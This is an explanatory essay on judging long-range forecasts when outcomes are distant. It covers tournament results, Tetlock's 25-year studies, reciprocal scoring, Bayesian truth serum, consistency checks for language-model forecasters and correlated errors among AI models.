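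Waiting until 2100 would hardly settle the disagreement about extinction. Nobody could score the forecasts if humanity died out, and survival would be only weak evidence for the lower one. Survival has a 94% chance under the 6% forecast and a 99% chance under the 1% forecast, so someone who finds them equally believable today should, if humanity survives, raise their confidence in the 1% forecast from 50% to only 51.3%.

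### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its September 2025 study of them, reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which suit such rules.

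The Institute also compared each person's accuracy with their beliefs about the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so a strong relationship is unlikely. A weak one could have been missed, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly. If a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1, which is too small to detect reliably among 169 people.

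The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. These results are weak evidence that the experts are also right about the danger from AI. All four reflect much the same fact, that AI improved faster than people expected, so they amount to little more than one successful forecast. Someone can also be right about the speed of progress and wrong about whether it will kill anyone. On green hydrogen, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for its cost in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and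 the actual figure was $7.50.

### How skill fades over 25 years

Another batch of questions resolves in 2030, but a few much older forecasts already show how accuracy changes over decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The questions asked which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which national borders would change. The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" columns show the score someone would get if they knew in advance how many changes would occur, but not where, and gave every case the same probability.

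| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Scores worsen with time partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, so comparing them with the base rate is more informative. On nuclear weapons, experts' errors were about a third as large as the base rate's at ten years and half as large at 25 years. On borders, experts did no better than others, and by 25 years everyone's forecasts were only slightly better than the base rate.

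So some forecasting skill can last 25 years, at least on questions like these. Tetlock and colleagues picked things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests that the good results came partly from easy questions and partly from unusually gifted forecasters.

The 1997 group also gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Experts on the spread of nuclear weapons put the chance within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. Since nobody used one, the experts have the better record. But for the next 100 years the experts said 40% and the others 42%, so knowing who had the better record would barely change a policymaker's estimate. A nuclear war before 2007 would also have reversed the ranking, giving the experts an average Brier score of 0.85 on these questions and the others 0.73.

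### Predicting what other forecasters will say

If the outcome is out of reach, organisers can score a forecast against other people's forecasts instead. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) call their version *Reciprocal Scoring*. It works as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with good track records and splits them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Everyone forecasts the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.
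3. The organiser works out each team's median.
4. The closer a forecaster comes to the other team's median, the more the organiser pays.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that forecasters have a reason to aim for the truth under these rules if they all expect the others to try to be accurate, because the most accurate answer is then the natural one to agree on. But they could also agree on a less accurate answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters can each say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If all three say 0, they all win the prize. The researchers' solution is to include at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious, so that matching everyone requires doing the work.

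The researchers tested the method on questions whose outcomes would become known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, and 17 superforecasters answered separately. The errors below are in standard deviations, where zero is the average for the group with no incentive and lower is better.

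| Group | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for matching the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prize drawn at random | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People trying to match the superforecasters made best guesses about as accurate as those of people trying to match the outcomes (p = 0.40), but did slightly worse when the researchers scored their full range of estimates (p = 0.03).

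This is encouraging, but the superforecasters in this experiment were competing for prizes based on what happened. The experiment shows that people can predict the forecasts of a panel that is itself trying to predict the outcome. On a question about 2100, the panel could only try to match other forecasters, and the experiment does not test whether forecasts would still be accurate in that case.

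Karger and colleagues did try the method on unanswerable questions. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted American Covid-19 deaths with and without 13 policies or bundles of policies, assuming that each would take effect immediately. This assumption, like FutureSearch's instructions, is meant to elicit causal forecasts. The teams converged on a ranking of the policies, which the researchers say holds up well in hindsight. But nobody saw the same pandemic under different policies, so the researchers' conclusion also depends on judgement.

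A forecaster under these rules also has reason to ignore what only they know. Suppose that each person has some evidence of their own and that everyone has read the same newspaper report, which is equally reliable. Someone who cares only about the truth should give the two equal weight. If r is the share of their motivation that comes from matching the others, the weight on their own evidence falls to

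(1 − r) / (2 − r)

At r = 0.9 this is 9%, so almost everyone repeats the newspaper. Karger and colleagues address this by using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams do not help when the article everybody reads is wrong.

The 2022 tournament used a related measure, how well participants predicted other people's views. Those who predicted them better gave lower estimates of every risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues add that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This counts against the worried participants' own risk estimates only to the extent that the average participant was right. The average view is also easier to predict for people who hold it.

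### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Peer prediction, a family of methods that includes reciprocal scoring, can also reward honest opinions. Suppose two engineers each study a proposed flood barrier. The organiser knows from past projects that when one honest engineer says a barrier will work, the other agrees 70% of the time. When one says it won't work, the other still says it will 40% of the time. The organiser therefore converts each engineer's answer into a 70% or 40% forecast that the other will say the barrier will work, and gives that forecast a Brier score.

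An engineer who thinks the barrier will work and says so is in effect forecasting a 70% chance that the other engineer will say it works, for an expected score of 0.21. If she says it won't work, she is forecasting 40% when the real chance is 70%, and her expected score worsens to 0.30. She therefore does better by being honest if the other engineer is honest. But if both skip the study and always say that barriers work, each gets (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, which is better than either can expect from being honest.

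The organiser also needs to know those percentages in advance. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this requirement by asking people for their own answer and the share of respondents they expect to give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. In this invented example, 100 engineers assess the barrier.

| Answer | Share giving it | Average predicted share | Score |
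|---|---|---|---|
| It will work | 40% | 25% | ln(0.40 / 0.25) = +0.47 |
| It won't work | 60% | 75% | ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22 |

(The average is a geometric mean, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.) The minority answer wins because it was surprisingly popular. People have a reason to answer honestly because they reasonably treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think. An engineer who believes in the barrier will expect more believers than the sceptics do, so she should expect the group to underestimate how common her view is.

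The argument assumes a large group whose members would all make the same predictions if they had the same opinion. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that Prelec's method makes people answer online surveys more honestly, but honest answers can still be wrong. If 20% of respondents believe a false rumour and respondents expected only 5% to believe it, the rumour scores ln(4), or 1.39, far more than either answer about the barrier. The method is also uninformative when everyone agrees. If 100 copies of an AI model all give the same answer and all predict that the others will too, the answer scores ln(1), or zero, whether it is true or false.

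### Probabilities that contradict each other

Consistency checks can reveal errors using only one forecaster's probabilities, before the outcome is known. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance that a treaty will survive until 2100 and a 50% chance that it won't. At those prices, someone could sell it a $0.60 ticket that pays $1 if the treaty survives and a $0.50 ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The AI would pay $1.10 and get back exactly $1, losing $0.10 either way, so at least one of its probabilities must be wrong.

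*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that contradict themselves less are also more accurate. The researchers generated sets of logically related questions, asked each model for its probabilities separately, and calculated the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from any contradictions. Their betting rule penalizes contradictions more heavily when probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. For two probabilities that should add up to 100%, it penalizes forecasts of 89% and 1% more than five times as heavily as 50% and 60%, although both pairs are off by ten points.

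The table shows how closely inconsistency correlated with the Brier score on resolved questions. If the correlation were 1, the consistency check could replace outcomes for comparing these forecasters.

| Check | Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Opposite | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
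| Rewording | Same probability for the same question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did well on both sets. It did better than a general knowledge test, where models' error rates correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38. Some of its lead may be luck, because there were ten checks to choose from, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. On the news questions, models that did better on the simplest check, which compares forecasts for an event and its opposite, tended to have worse Brier scores.

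Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to reduce contradictions among them. The adjusted answers did better on the checks used for the adjustment but were not reliably more accurate. A model that always answers 50% also passes several of the checks, even though its forecasts carry no information. A high score is therefore most informative when developers have not trained the model to achieve it.

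For forecasts about 2100, consistency checks are better at exposing estimates that mean little than at choosing between careful forecasters. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. Such a large change from rewording the question is a good reason to ignore both sets of answers. But a 6% chance of extinction and a 1% chance can each belong to a consistent set of beliefs.

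### Models that make the same mistakes

Comparing AI systems with each other is easy, but it works badly if they are wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing. Errors overlapped more among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models from different companies.

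*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a newer test, found even more overlap. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time but was often outvoted.

These were exam questions, and errors in forecasts may overlap more or less than this. There is some reason to expect a lot of overlap, since the models have read much of the same text and those in tournaments often see the same market prices. Two models with overlapping errors could do very well at reciprocal scoring by predicting each other's mistakes. Using one model to grade another has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated weaker models because it marked mistakes it shared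 with them as correct.

### When agreement still counts

Defenders of these methods can rightly reply that agreement between skilled forecasters is informative if they reached their views independently. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging helped most with 25-year forecasts. Individual errors partly cancel out, so the average can be good even when most of the forecasts in it are not.

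Agreement among AI models can also be informative. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models tested had apparently got wrong. All 37 chose the same answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others. The paper attributes this agreement to flaws in the test.

The weight that agreement between advisers deserves depends on how much their errors overlap. In this invented example, two advisers each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. The 60% and 87% rates of shared wrong answers come from the two studies above.

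| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Same answer when both wrong | Chance they are right if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| Partly shared | 72% | 12% | 60% | 91% |
| Mostly shared | 78% | 18% | 87% | 83% |

In the last row, getting the same answer from a second adviser raises the chance of being right by only three points. Asking more advisers of the same kind doesn't help much either. If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.5, even a thousand of them provide no more information than two independent ones.

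Humans share blind spots too, as the superforecasters did about the mathematics Olympiad. But developers can measure how often AI systems make the same mistakes on questions that have already resolved, and they should do so before treating the systems' agreement about 2100 as evidence. If the accountant asks three chatbots whether her profession will still exist in 2050 and they all say yes, she should want to know how often they were wrong together on earlier questions. A slightly less accurate adviser who makes different mistakes might be better to ask next.
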